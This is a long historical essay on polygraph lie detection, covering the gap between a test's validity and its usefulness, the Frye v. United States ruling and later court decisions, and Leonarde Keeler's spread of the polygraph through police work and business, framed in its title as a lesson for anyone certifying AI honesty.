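# How lie detectors gained legal and institutional authority without proof that they work, and what this means for certifying AI honesty

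## What lie detectors record, and the difference between validity and usefulness

A lie detector is any device or procedure whose users say it shows whether a statement is a lie. The best known is the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse and sweating while they answer questions. Police use it on suspects, and police departments and security agencies use it on job applicants and staff. *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing* (Ruscio, 2005) notes that Americans have used the polygraph extensively since the early twentieth century, but that it has been less popular elsewhere. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a scientific review for the US government, names Israel, Japan and Canada as the notable exceptions.

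Few people doubt that the polygraph records pulse and breathing. The dispute is over whether those recordings can be used to judge who is lying. Practitioners claim that certain bodily responses are stronger when people lie, and that a trained examiner can tell from those responses who is lying. They do not claim that the instrument measures deception directly. The examiner asks the questions, runs the instrument and judges the result. It is hard to tell how much of the verdict comes from the instrument and how much from the examiner without following a session from start to finish.

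### The course of a session

*What to Expect on the Day*, a guide on a British polygraph website, tells readers to allow at least 90 minutes for a session and to expect to spend most of it talking, with no sensors attached. After the examinee gives written consent, the examiner explains the procedure, asks about medical history and goes through every test question so that they both understand the wording the same way. This interview alone can last from half an hour to two hours or more.

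The interview also has a persuasive purpose. In many sessions the examiner gives a demonstration called the "stimulation test", whose main purpose, according to the National Research Council, is to create or strengthen the expectation that the polygraph can tell truth from lies. The examinee picks a playing card, or a number between three and seven, and then denies having picked each possible card or number while the polygraph runs. Afterwards the examiner points to the place on the chart where the lie shows. In some versions the examiner already knows the card because he has stacked the deck. During the interview the examiner also forms an impression of the examinee, which may influence everything the examiner does afterwards.

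The examiner then asks the test questions, all answerable with yes or no. People's bodies differ so much that the size of a reaction alone means nothing, so the examiner compares each person's reactions to different questions. "Relevant" questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" In the oldest technique, the examiner compares reactions to these with reactions to neutral questions such as "Is today Monday?" A more elaborate technique, the comparison question test, uses questions meant to make even an honest person uneasy, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" The examiner steers the examinee towards answering "no", on the assumption that nearly everyone who does so is lying. An innocent person should then worry more about this vague question than about a robbery she knows she did not commit, while a robber should worry more about the robbery.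 In a variant, the examiner tells the examinee to lie in reply to the comparison questions.

In a concealed information test, by contrast, an examiner investigating a burglary might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door or the bathroom window, when only the burglar and the investigators know the answer. Stronger reactions to the correct details across several such questions suggest that the examinee recognises them.

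The polygraph records the examinee's reactions on a chart. Some examiners judge the chart by eye. Others score each reaction between +3 and −3, add up the scores and compare the total with fixed cut-offs to classify the result as deception, no deception or inconclusive. The National Research Council calls these cut-offs policy choices, a description that some practitioners may resist because it makes the procedure sound less objective.

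A "failed" chart seldom ends the session. The examiner may ask why the examinee seems to have a problem with a certain question. She may have misunderstood it, in which case he explains it and runs another chart, or she may disclose something. The US government's own *Federal Polygraph Handbook* (1998) defines an examination as including a post-test phase "which may include the interrogation of the examinee". So a person can fail for reasons that have little to do with the chart. FBI officials told the National Research Council that they might turn down not only applicants whose charts pointed to deception, but also those who admitted something disqualifying, mentioned a matter they had left off the application form, or seemed to be trying to trick the instrument.

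### From a reaction to a judgement of deception

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* describes the basic function of a lie detector as recording "signs of internal stress that a subject is thought to undergo" when answering falsely. The words "is thought to" mark the link between lying and stress as an assumption. To infer a lie from a chart, an examiner has to assume that lying produces a particular state of mind, that this state produces particular changes in the body, that the instrument picks up those changes, that the scoring picks out the ones that matter, and that nothing else in the examination produces the same pattern.

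The last assumption is the weakest. Stress, fear, guilt, anger and excitement can all produce the same responses, and the National Research Council concluded that these "are not uniquely related to deception". Similarly, some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it. The reading is correct, but a diagnosis of chronic hypertension would be wrong. Many polygraph examiners themselves expect a suspect to react differently to an examiner hired by the defence than to one hired by the prosecution.

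Defenders reasonably reply that the comparison questions are there to address this problem. Someone who is nervous throughout will react to every question, and only the difference between reactions counts. But this works only if the examinee is about equally nervous about each question. An innocent examinee can usually work out which question could get her fired or jailed, and she may fear that question most because she expects nobody to believe her. A guilty one may have learned to control his breathing, or may not care much. The comparison therefore reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, and experiments are needed to show by how much.

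Critics and polygraph examiners agree that "she is lying" is an inference from bodily reactions. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, an article from the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, describes the polygraph as a "probabilistic and non-deterministic test".

### Validity, utility and a theft

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, which for a lie detector is deception. Reliability is the degree to which repeated tests or different examiners agree. *On the Fallibility of Lie Detection* warns that a highly reliable test may still have little use if its validity is low. For example, two examiners can agree on every chart and be wrong about the same people. To establish validity, researchers have to compare test results with the truth as established in some other way. They also need a tested theory of why the method works,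 because without one they can't tell whether it will work with people and situations that the experiments left out.

Utility refers to the benefits a test brings whether or not it is valid. A polygraph programme may deter dishonest people from applying for a job, reassure the public, and draw out admissions, which are what people disclose before, during or after the test, as distinct from what the instrument records. The National Research Council compares the deterrent effect to that of a bogus window sticker announcing a burglar alarm, which makes a house safer if burglars believe it.

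A lie detector test can be useful without being valid, as an invented example shows. Two thousand dollars disappear from the office of a garden centre over a weekend. Four employees have keys, and the owner hires an examiner to test them. Dana, who took the money, goes first. The examiner has her draw a card from a stacked deck and deny every card, then shows her on the chart where she lied about the seven of clubs. He takes off the sensors and starts going through the questions about the theft. Before he has recorded her answer to any of them, Dana tells him that she took the money and that it is in her car.

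The session was useful. Dana's confession is true, the owner has his money back, and three innocent people go home without being tested. Dana confessed because she believed the polygraph was about to detect a lie about the theft, but it recorded nothing about the theft, so it cannot have detected one.

Now suppose she keeps quiet, reacts strongly to the question about the money, and confesses when the examiner presses her on it. This looks much more like detection, and it may be. The National Research Council would attribute an admission to the test's validity only in roughly this kind of case, where the examiner asks about a part of the chart that correctly indicated deception. But Dana might have confessed just as readily if he had pressed her after an unremarkable chart, a possibility the examiner didn't test.

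Her colleague Luis is innocent, but an earlier employer sacked him over missing stock and he dreads the same question. If Luis goes first, the examiner presses him. He will probably keep denying it, but he might confess. In a 1991 study by Meyer and Youngjohn, which the National Research Council cites, researchers used a bogus polygraph to show people that they had supposedly reacted strongly to a question about a minor theft they had not committed. Seventeen percent then admitted the theft.

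Once Dana confesses, the inquiry closes and the examiner counts a success. But if she lies, passes and never confesses, he may never learn that he was wrong. An examiner can therefore spend a whole career counting successes and become sincerely convinced that the instrument is accurate, without ever having had a fair chance to find out about his misses.

### The bogus pipeline

Psychologists call what happened to Dana in the first version of the story the "bogus pipeline" effect. In a bogus pipeline experiment, people disclose more because they believe a machine can read them, although it can't do what the experimenters claim. *The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) introduced the name. Jones and Sigall wanted to avoid the polite answers that people give on questionnaires, and they started from the premise that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine".

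Jones and Sigall describe several ways of making the machine convincing. In one experiment, each subject filled in a short questionnaire about films and music while an accomplice, posing as another subject, secretly copied her answers. The experimenter then attached electrodes to her forearms, had her hold a steering wheel that was locked in place, and told her that the apparatus picked up her first, undistorted impulse to turn it. As he read out the same questions, lights flashed on a "computer" and the accomplice, in the next room, moved a needle to the answers she had given earlier. The experimenter also invited her to try to fool the device. Jones and Sigall report that after such preparation, subjects seemed much more willing to express dislikes that people normally hide. They add that popular belief in the lie detector had made the deception easier.

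The attitude experiments could not show that the harsher answers were truer, because nobody knew what the subjects really felt. In a later study by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, the experimenters knew that students had received information in advance on how to answer a classroom test. Of the 20 students attached to the inert machine, 13 admitted having had the information, compared with one of the 20 questioned without it. The groups were small and the stakes far lower than in a criminal case, but research on other topics has found similar effects. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley pooled the research on smoking in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking* and found that a larger proportion of people called themselves frequent smokers under a bogus pipeline than on a questionnaire alone.

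Defenders of the polygraph can point to many admissions of serious crimes and security violations from people whom background checks and ordinary interviews had already cleared. Other evidence later confirmed many of these admissions, and the National Research Council does not doubt the accounts. They are good evidence that something in the session works, but they cannot show that it is the chart, because an inert machine might have produced the same admissions. A study would settle the matter if it connected some examinees to a working polygraph and others to one that printed another person's chart, without the examinees or examiners knowing, and then counted the true admissions in each group. The National Research Council looked for a study of this kind and found none.

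This kind of usefulness also depends on the subject believing in the test. It works on Dana because she does not know about the stacked deck. A trained spy who does know has no reason to confess, which leaves the examiner with only the chart.

### Known incidents and general screening

The garden centre inquiry is a specific-incident test, which concerns one known event. The examiner can ask about the stolen money and that weekend. A screening test is given to applicants or employees when no particular offence is known, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?"

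A screening question about mishandling classified material means different things to different people. One employee may react because he remembers carrying a classified report across a yard without wrapping it properly, while another who did the same doesn't think it relevant. Examiners also usually have no missing money or fingerprint to check the answers against afterwards, and they can't use the concealed information test because they have no secret detail to ask about. Screening job applicants also requires predicting future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, for example predicting that someone who lied about drug use will leak secrets. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory to support that inference. Good results in theft inquiries, where they exist, therefore do not show that screening works.

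The two uses also produce different mistakes. A false positive is a truthful person judged deceptive, and a false negative is a deceptive person judged truthful. An examiner can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off, but this increases the other. He cannot choose the base rate, which is the share of the people tested who are deceptive about the matter asked. In the garden centre it is one in four. Among thousands of government employees tested for espionage it is presumably tiny, in which case most of the people who fail will be telling the truth unless false positives are extremely rare.

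An agency that wanted confessions or deterrence could openly defend the polygraph on those grounds. In practice, a lie detector's authority usually rests on the belief that it detects lies, and that belief can spread without evidence. The National Research Council identifies several things that encourage it, including certified examiners, partly secret training and rooms that resemble a clinic or laboratory. Laws, licences and employers' needs may encourage it just as much. Where a court, company or government has had to decide how far to trust such a test, or where someone now offers to certify that an AI system is honest, the main question is what gave the test its standing, if not evidence of validity. It is also worth asking who wanted the test, what evidence they had and what happened to the people it misjudged.

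## Frye v. United States: the courts refuse the test in 1923

Courts spend much of their time deciding whom to believe, so promoters of lie detectors had good reason to want a judge's approval. In *Frye v. United States*, the first American appeals court to consider such a test refused to allow it. The device was a blood-pressure cuff, not a polygraph, but judges applied the ruling to polygraphs for seventy years, and in some states for longer.

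### The killing of Dr Brown

On the Saturday after Thanksgiving in 1920, someone shot and killed Robert Wade Brown in the front hall of his house in Washington, where friends had gathered to celebrate a Howard University football victory. Brown was a doctor and the president of an insurance company. *On Evidence* (Lepore, 2015), a history of the case drawn from court files and letters, calls him the richest black man in the city. His family and his company offered $1,000 for information about the killer, but for months they learned nothing.

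In the summer of 1921 the police arrested a young black man, James Alphonso Frye, for a robbery. John R. Francis, a dentist in whose office Frye sometimes worked, told them Frye had admitted killing Dr. Brown. Frye then signed a confession. He said he had gone to Brown for gonorrhoea medicine without enough money to pay for it, Brown had knocked him down, and his gun had gone off in the struggle. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, a newspaper reported at the time that Frye was one dollar short and had offered the pistol as security.

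Frye had retracted his confession by the time he was tried for first-degree murder, which carried the death penalty. He said that Francis and a detective had talked him into confessing by telling him that the police would drop the robbery charge, that the murder charge would collapse because he had an alibi, and that he would get a share of the reward. He also said that Francis was the real killer. But his alibi was weak. He claimed to have been at the house of a woman who was now dying, so his lawyers could only read out a statement from her. Another woman, whom he said he had been with, never testified. Two of Brown's friends told the jury that they had seen Frye at the doctor's house that night. The defence therefore had to persuade the jury that Frye had lied to the police in 1921 and was telling the truth now.

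### Marston and his blood-pressure test

William Moulton Marston, a psychologist with a law degree, offered to supply the proof. He had trained at Harvard under Hugo Münsterberg. In 1907, Münsterberg had tested a confessed assassin and told a reporter that every word of the man's confession was true, but a jury acquitted the union leader whom the confession implicated. Marston had since developed his own deception test, based on systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts.

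He theorized that lying takes effort, unlike telling the truth, and that this effort and the fear of being caught raise blood pressure. He knew that honest people are also afraid of being tested, but he thought he could tell the two kinds of fear apart by how the pressure changed during questioning. An honest person's pressure should be highest at the start and fall as she gets used to the questions, while a liar's should rise further and keep rising as the questions get closer to what he is hiding.

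This was a real attempt to tell fear from deception, but it assumed that innocent people calm down. An innocent man facing execution may not calm down when the questions turn to the murder. Frye later recalled that Marston began with several questions unrelated to the case and then suddenly went into every detail of it.

The measurements were also crude. *Marston & Frye* (Wygant, 2009), an article for polygraph examiners, describes how Marston inflated the cuff about five times a minute, listened for the pulse with a stethoscope, wrote down the readings and then graphed them. The polygraph, which John Larson was then developing for the police in Berkeley, California, recorded several bodily changes continuously.

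Marston had some evidence. In 1917 a committee of the National Research Council asked him to try his test on real cases. He examined twenty criminal defendants in Boston and reported that other evidence had later confirmed his judgement in all twenty. One was a woman accused of stealing a ring, whom he judged innocent. The confirmation was that a judge had dismissed her case after learning of her accuser's bad reputation, which doesn't show that she hadn't taken the ring. The following January Marston tested eighteen messengers after a theft of surgical instruments from a government building, and, Lepore reports, the test failed. He never published those results. He did publish an experiment with a staged theft at an army camp, in which he classified 34 of 35 suspects correctly from their graphs, while the officers who had questioned them using the same test got 26 right. The committee's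 chairman was enthusiastic, but he reported that not all its members had confidence in the work.

By 1922 Marston was teaching an evening course in legal psychology at American University in Washington. Frye's two lawyers, Richard Mattingly and Lester Wood, were enrolled in it. Marston later wrote that the lawyers had come to him for help, and earlier historians assumed much the same. Lepore, who found the enrolment records, concludes that Marston and the lawyers planned the trial as a test case for the device. A letter Marston wrote ten days after the verdict supports her. In it he said he had not expected a lower court to admit the test, but thought the time was right to seek a precedent from the Supreme Court. A conviction that produced a good appeal was much more useful to Marston than to Frye, who needed an acquittal.

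On June 10, 1922, Marston tested Frye in the District of Columbia jail and concluded that he was innocent and that his confession was entirely false. The *Washington Daily News* reported that the test had shown Frye to be truthful.

### The trial judge's reasons

Mattingly called Marston to the stand on July 20. Judge Walter McCoy would not let Marston testify, or even let the defence try to show that he was an expert.

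McCoy first objected that Marston had tested what Frye said in June, while the jury had to decide whether Frye was telling the truth in July. Mattingly offered to have Frye tested again on his courtroom testimony, but McCoy replied that it was too late. McCoy also thought the decision belonged to the jurors, who had watched Frye speak, and said, "That is what the jury is for."

McCoy's remaining objection was that the science wasn't ready. He told Mattingly that courts should wait until a method's results were common knowledge, as with the telephone, or until someone had demonstrated "an infallible instrument". No kind of evidence is infallible, and Mattingly pointed out that courts already heard psychiatrists, whose opinions were much less certain. But McCoy, who claimed to have spent less than five minutes on Marston's publications, had noticed an important gap in them. He couldn't tell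 whether the court in one of the Boston cases had acted on the test or on what it learned afterwards. He said a scientist has to exclude other variables before drawing a conclusion.

Better experiments could overcome the objection that the science is unproven, but if only jurors may judge truthfulness, courts would have to exclude even a perfect lie detector. American judges have combined the two objections ever since.

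The jury took less than an hour to convict Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life in prison. Marston claimed that his test had saved Frye's life, because the jurors had heard the defence offer it. Wygant, who is otherwise scathing about Marston, thinks this possible. Lepore thinks the jury probably believed the part of the confession in which the gun went off by accident. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

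### The general acceptance test

On appeal, Mattingly and Wood dropped their other complaints about the trial and argued only that McCoy should have heard Marston's testimony. Frye came to resent this, writing in 1945 that his lawyers had objected to more than a hundred points at the trial but raised only the lie detector on appeal.

The appeal also went badly for reasons unrelated to science. In March 1923, days after the lawyers filed their papers, federal agents arrested Marston on fraud charges arising from the collapse of a fabric company he had founded. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January, a month after the court had ruled. Lepore suspects the arrest is partly why the ruling was so short. She may be right, but the judges mentioned neither the arrest nor Marston's name.

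In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the defence argued that courts should hear an expert whenever a question lies outside ordinary experience. The D.C. Circuit added the condition that a scientific principle behind expert testimony must first have won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judges wrote that it is hard to say exactly when a principle passes from an experimental stage to a demonstrable one. They found that Marston's test had not yet gained that standing "among physiological and psychological authorities".

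This is the general acceptance test. It suits judges, who are not scientists, because they can ask what scientists think instead of evaluating the experiments themselves. It also produced the right answer on the evidence Marston had in 1923. But the answer depends on who belongs to the "particular field", and the judges chose physiologists and psychologists without explaining why. Had they chosen the people who gave deception tests, they would have been asking Marston and a handful of others to judge their own work. The problem grew as polygraph examiners became a profession, because a court that treated examiners as the field would find general acceptance among people who earn their living from polygraph tests.

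Choosing psychologists as the relevant field doesn't settle whether the tests were accepted either. In 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick asked 88 members of the American Psychological Association whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider. Lepore recounts that eighteen said yes, thirteen said no and seven were doubtful. Supporters outnumbered opponents but made up slightly less than half of the 38 who replied, and the judges in *Frye* had not said what share of a field must agree. Marston, one of the 38, thought the tests should reach a jury only through an expert.

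It is also unclear what the field has to accept. A physiologist could agree that fear raises blood pressure without agreeing that anyone can recognise a lie from the rise. Even a field that accepts a method may be wrong about it. General acceptance is at best indirect evidence that a method is valid, and its worth depends on whether those who accept the method have examined good experiments and have no stake in the result.

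### The story that Frye was innocent

Many came to believe that Marston had been right that Frye was innocent, which would have given supporters of lie detection a powerful answer to the ruling. *Licensing of Detection of Deception Operators in Illinois* (Moenssens, 1964) stated in a footnote that Frye's innocence was later established, citing a 1948 report of the New York Judicial Council. In other versions of the story, someone else confessed and Frye went free after a few years.

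Marston helped start it. In a magazine article that Wygant quotes, Marston wrote that the jury acquitted Frye of first-degree murder, that Frye was sentenced "on another charge", and that this allowed time for an investigation that confirmed the test. The other charge was second-degree murder of the same man. Wygant found no such investigation.

James Starrs, a law professor who went back to the trial records, reported in *A Still-Life Watercolor* (1982) that the facts of the case had "become seriously distorted with the passage of time." He also noticed that Frye's own version changed from one pardon application to the next, and he thought Frye was probably guilty.

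Frye's later life is the best evidence against the story. He stayed in prison until June 1939, nearly eighteen years after his arrest, and left on parole. He applied for pardons in 1934 and 1936 and kept trying after his release, finally writing to President Truman in 1945, but the government refused him every time. He died in the 1950s, still convicted of the murder. If anyone had established his innocence in the 1920s, he would hardly have needed to keep asking.

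None of this proves that Frye was guilty. People sometimes confess to crimes they didn't commit, most of the police reports no longer exist, and Frye believed that racial prejudice had decided his case. Nobody has independently established the truth, so *Frye* can't be counted as either a success or a proven failure for Marston's test.

### Later attempts to get the polygraph into court

Most American courts followed the ruling. Few seem to have cared that Marston's cuff and stethoscope had little in common with the polygraph, and this still irritates examiners. Wygant points out that the Frye judges wrote "not yet" and "thus far", which left room for a later court to decide differently if better evidence appeared.

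One New York court did so in 1938. In *People v. Kenny*, a county judge heard Father Walter Summers, a Fordham University professor, testify about a device that recorded only changes in the skin's electrical resistance. Summers claimed more than 99 percent accuracy based on 6,000 tests, and the judge accepted the figure as a reason to admit the evidence. Moenssens, who favoured giving the polygraph another hearing, said the estimate was generally considered exaggerated. The jury acquitted Kenny, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Later that year, Summers was ready to test an accused murderer in *People v. Forte*, but the trial judge refused. New York's highest court upheld the refusal because the record contained no evidence of general recognition that the device could detect deception.

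Some courts then avoided the question of validity by admitting a polygraph result if both sides had agreed to this before the test. Moenssens describes *People v. Houser* (1948), in which a California defendant signed an agreement that the examiner was qualified and that the result would be evidence whether he passed or failed. He failed, and his lawyer objected, but the appeal court would not let him withdraw from the agreement merely because he disliked the result.

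But the bargain did not always bind the state. In *Boeche v. State* (1949), Nebraska prosecutors agreed to release a woman if the polygraph showed her to be innocent. The examiner found her truthful, but the prosecutors broke their promise, and the state's supreme court allowed it because the test had no scientific acceptance. In Wisconsin, a man named Le Fevre passed a test, and the prosecution, dissatisfied with the result, had him take another. He passed that too, but the prosecution tried him anyway. The trial judge kept the examiners' reports from the jury. In 1943 the state's supreme court approved this, but it also called the results very significant and reversed the conviction.

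Admitting lie detector results by agreement has some advantages. Neither side knows the result when it signs, so both take a comparable risk, and neither can try several examiners and reveal only a favourable result. But agreement does not make the test more accurate, since two parties could also agree to be bound by a coin toss. A jury that hears the result may not realise that the court admitted it because the parties agreed, not because of the science.

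In 1993, the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case that did not concern lie detection, that the Federal Rules of Evidence of 1975 had replaced the general acceptance test. Ebert explains in *Frye after Daubert* that general acceptance was therefore no longer a precondition for admitting expert evidence in federal courts. Federal judges now have to assess the reliability of that evidence themselves. The court suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and how widely experts accept it.

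In theory this gave the polygraph a better chance, because a defendant could present accuracy studies to a judge even if most psychologists remained sceptical, but little changed in practice. Wygant, who believes that numerous studies support the modern polygraph, concedes that federal judges almost never admit it when the other side objects. A judge can also exclude it if they think a long argument about it would hinder the jury more than help.

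Courts have also excluded evidence from newer lie detectors under both *Frye* and *Daubert*, though the two standards apply different tests. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeal court upheld the exclusion of lie detection evidence from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. The method failed the *Daubert* standard, and nobody had fully tested it in real-world settings. Two years earlier, a New York court had excluded the same kind of evidence under *Frye*.

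State courts are less uniform. *Frye's Backstory* counts 29 states that always excluded polygraph results and 15 that admitted them when both sides had agreed beforehand. Only New Mexico admitted them routinely. These figures cover only 45 states and rest on sources from 2007 and 2012, so some states may have changed their rules since. Lepore wrote in 2015 that 15 states and the District of Columbia still used *Frye*'s general acceptance test.

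### A defendant's right to present a passed test

Excluding polygraph evidence protects defendants when the prosecution offers it, but is harder to justify when the defendant offers it, because people on trial for their liberty can normally present evidence in their own defense. The Supreme Court considered this issue in 1998 in the case of Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant in Air Force drug investigations.

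According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. v. Scheffer* (1998), an Air Force examiner tested Scheffer on the polygraph and found "no deception" when he denied having used drugs since enlisting. A urine test then showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken any and wanted to use the polygraph result to support his claim, but a 1991 military rule banned all polygraph evidence.

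The urine test could not establish whether Scheffer had lied, even though a laboratory result is better evidence than most investigators ever get. If he had taken the drug without knowing it, he was telling the truth and the polygraph examiner was right.

Scheffer's lawyers argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence, but Thomas (1998), writing for the court in *United States v. Scheffer*, held that it did not. The government had legitimate reasons for the ban, which LexPlug's *United States v. Scheffer Case Brief* lists as keeping out unreliable evidence, preserving the jury's role in judging credibility and avoiding side disputes about the test. Eight of the nine justices accepted the reliability reason, but only three joined Thomas on the other two.

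The argument about the jury depends on jurors being good at spotting lies. Mattingly and Wood had attacked that assumption in their brief for Frye, complaining that people judge witnesses by arbitrary signs such as a look in the eyes or a flushed face. They had experienced the limits of human observation in their own evening class, when a stranger sent by Marston to deliver a message stood sharpening a long green-handled knife on his glove. The eighteen lawyers in the room noticed an average of 34 out of 147 details, and none mentioned the knife. But the weakness of human observers isn't evidence that a blood-pressure test works. To justify admitting a lie detector, someone would have to show that jurors who hear its result reach correct verdicts more often than jurors who don't.

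A defence lawyer can also have a client tested privately, keep quiet about a failure and bring a pass to court. Juries would then hear only a selected group of results, which is a problem even if the test has some validity. An agreement made before the test reduces this problem, and a rule requiring the defence to disclose every test would too.

The government's own position was awkward too, because in 1998 it both persuaded the court that polygraph results were too doubtful for a court-martial and issued the *Federal Polygraph Handbook* for its own examiners. A conviction does need stronger proof than an investigator's decision about what to do next, but that difference doesn't show that the test is accurate enough for either purpose.

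### Uses outside the courtroom

The judges in *Frye* decided only what an expert may tell a jury. Their ruling did not stop detectives from testing suspects, shop owners from testing their staff or government departments from testing their clerks.

Excluding the test did not even keep its effects out of trials. If a suspect confesses during a polygraph session, prosecutors may be able to use the confession, although the chart is inadmissible. *Frye's Backstory* notes that jurors assessing such a confession would not learn that the police had used a polygraph to get it. The historian Geoffrey Bunn, whom the article cites, argues that using the polygraph this way can be as coercive as a beating, since officers can tell a suspect that he has failed when he hasn't. Prosecutors also used polygraph results when deciding whom to charge, as the broken promise in *Boeche* shows.

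Marston did well enough without the courts' approval. He moved to Hollywood, worked as a consultant for Universal Studios, appeared in a razor blade advertisement and created Wonder Woman, whose golden lasso forces people to tell the truth. But the instrument that spread through American police stations and businesses was the polygraph of Larson and his younger colleague Leonarde Keeler. Around the time of Frye's trial, Larson had written to Marston about people who "lied without any appreciable change of blood pressure". Police chiefs and employers could use the polygraph without explaining such cases to a judge or showing that any scientific field accepted the test.

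## Leonarde Keeler and the spread of the polygraph through police work and business

The first criminal investigation with a polygraph ended in a confession. In the spring of 1921, someone was stealing from the women living in College Hall, a residence at the University of California in Berkeley. August Vollmer, the town's police chief, put John Larson on the case. Larson, a physiologist by training, was the first American police officer with a doctorate. After reading Marston's articles on blood pressure, he had built a machine that recorded blood pressure and breathing continuously on paper.

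Larson tested the residents, alternating relevant and neutral questions. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* gives the number of women as 38, though other accounts give 90. According to the magazine, the thief was so chagrined at being found out that she later confessed.

The chart may have identified her, but a thief who only believed that the machine had caught her would have had the same reason to confess as Dana at the garden centre. The historian Ken Alder notes in *The Lie Detectors* that the case showed the police they might use the machine to extract confessions.

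Vollmer then recruited Leonarde Keeler, a friend's teenage son and an amateur magician. According to a 2007 American Scientist review of Alder's book, Vollmer planned for Larson to validate the machine scientifically while Keeler improved it mechanically. By 1926 Keeler had built a standard, portable version, and in the 1930s he added a pen that recorded sweating. Police departments used the machine without waiting for Larson to validate it, and he eventually lost faith in the technique.

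### Keeler's procedure

Larson and Keeler both moved to Chicago. Larson used his machine at a research institute to explore young people's feelings of guilt. He also trained as a doctor and became a forensic psychiatrist. He thought courts should not accept polygraph results without supporting evidence. Keeler joined the Scientific Crime Detection Laboratory at Northwestern University, which two businessmen had helped set up after the St Valentine's Day massacre of 1929. He trained police officers there. He also patented his instrument, took private clients and founded the first polygraph school, which by 1948 offered police and military personnel a six-week course.

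Keeler readily admitted that "there is no such thing as a 'lie detector.'" He compared his work to medical diagnosis, in which an instrument supplies data and an expert interprets them. But a doctor can often find out later whether the diagnosis was right.

Alder thinks that Keeler's most important invention was his way of questioning people. A session began with the stimulation test, the card trick Keeler had added to the procedure. He claimed that the machine found the right card in 58 of 60 trials. Bunn (2019), in *Supposing that truth is a woman, what then?*, explains that Keeler controlled which card the person picked.

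The examiner asked the suspect about the crime, looked at the chart and told her that she had failed the test. Sometimes he believed this, and sometimes he was bluffing. Either way, she now had reason to think that further denial was useless and that a confession might at least earn her a lighter sentence. Prosecutors could then use the confession in court without introducing the chart.

Alder found surveys from the 1930s in which Keeler and his followers obtained confessions from 60 percent of the people they accused of lying. The Indiana State Police obtained confessions from 6 percent. Larson, who forbade his students to bluff, had trained their examiner. The Indiana suspects may have differed in other ways, and a single examiner is a small sample, but the instruments can hardly explain a tenfold difference. The gap suggests that most of Keeler's confessions came from the accusation and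 the bluffing. Alder leaves open how many of those confessions were true.

### How counting confessions inflates accuracy

Each confession also gave the examiner evidence that he had been right. Suppose an examiner tests 40 suspects, one in each of 40 separate thefts, and half of them are guilty. His polygraph is broken and prints random charts, so half of the guilty and half of the innocent fail. He presses everyone who fails. Of the ten guilty people he presses, eight confess, and none of the innocent ones do.

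| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 10, of whom 8 confess | 10, of whom none confess |
| Passed the test | 10 | 10 |

The examiner has judged 20 of the 40 correctly, about as many as he would get by tossing a coin. Yet when he checks his files for cases in which the truth came out, he finds eight confessions, all from people he had failed, and concludes that he is right 100 percent of the time. Ten thieves passed, and unless other evidence turns up, nobody will learn that he was wrong about them. The ten innocent people who failed don't count against him either, because he assumes they are guilty people who refused to confess. If two of them confessed falsely, he would count those as correct too, for ten out of ten.

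A better polygraph would not change this percentage. If the examiner classified 32 of the 40 correctly, the confessions would still suggest that he was always right, so we can't use the percentage to tell a good test from a useless one.

When the police suspect several people of the same theft, one person's confession clears the others, so the files may also contain some passes that were confirmed as correct. The confession can expose a mistake if the examiner had already failed one of the innocent suspects. But an examiner who stops testing at the first failure and presses that person to confess will seldom discover such a mistake.

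To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to establish guilt independently of the test and include the people who passed, which is hard to do in real investigations. Laboratory researchers know who is lying because they have told people to lie, but Invention & Technology points out that a student who has acted out a theft does not feel what a murder suspect feels. Polygraph specialists, many of them trained only in law and police work, usually reported accuracy of 90 to 95 percent from such studies.

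J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, turned against lie detectors after one led to the wrong suspect in a Florida kidnapping. The FBI resisted the polygraph in the 1930s and 1940s, while police departments across the country were adopting it.

### An alternative to the third degree

In the early 1920s, American police often obtained confessions by beating or torturing suspects, a practice they called the "third degree". Alder says Vollmer wanted to replace it with something humane and scientific. In an interview for Hautzinger's *Why America Is the Only Country That Embraced the Lie Detector*, Alder adds that American police forces answered to local governments, lacked the national standards and civil service rules of British or French forces, and were notably corrupt. Reformers hoped the lie detector would restrain the police as well as catch criminals, and Larson and Keeler soon tested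 police officers with it.

This was an improvement for a suspect who would otherwise have been beaten. Keeler's polygraph work also helped free a Chicago man wrongly convicted of murder, and Keeler played himself in *Call Northside 777*, the 1948 film based on the case.

But a suspect can be coerced without being hit. Larson came to believe that the lie detector, as many places used it, was "nothing more than a psychological third degree." The examiner usually questioned the suspect without a lawyer present, and he could misrepresent the chart. A deceived suspect can still refuse to confess, while a beaten one may be unable to, but an innocent person who believes she has failed a scientific test may decide that confessing is her least bad option. Lying to her about the result also leaves no physical evidence for a judge to notice, as a beating may. In 1965, the year he died, Larson called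 his invention a "Frankenstein's monster" that he had spent more than 40 years fighting.

### From suspects to employees

Keeler saw a market in private business as early as 1931, and during the 1930s he persuaded some corporate managers to test their employees' loyalty. Most companies that used the polygraph adopted it only after the Second World War. They used it to screen job applicants, investigate thefts and deter misconduct by testing staff periodically. Invention & Technology reports that use of the lie detector in the United States grew tenfold in the decade before 1960.

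Employers had even less chance than the police of discovering their mistakes. A detective who let a thief go might eventually catch her for something else, but a shop owner who turned away an honest applicant because of her polygraph chart never saw how she would have behaved on the job. He also didn't need a confession that would stand up in court, since he could hire someone else.

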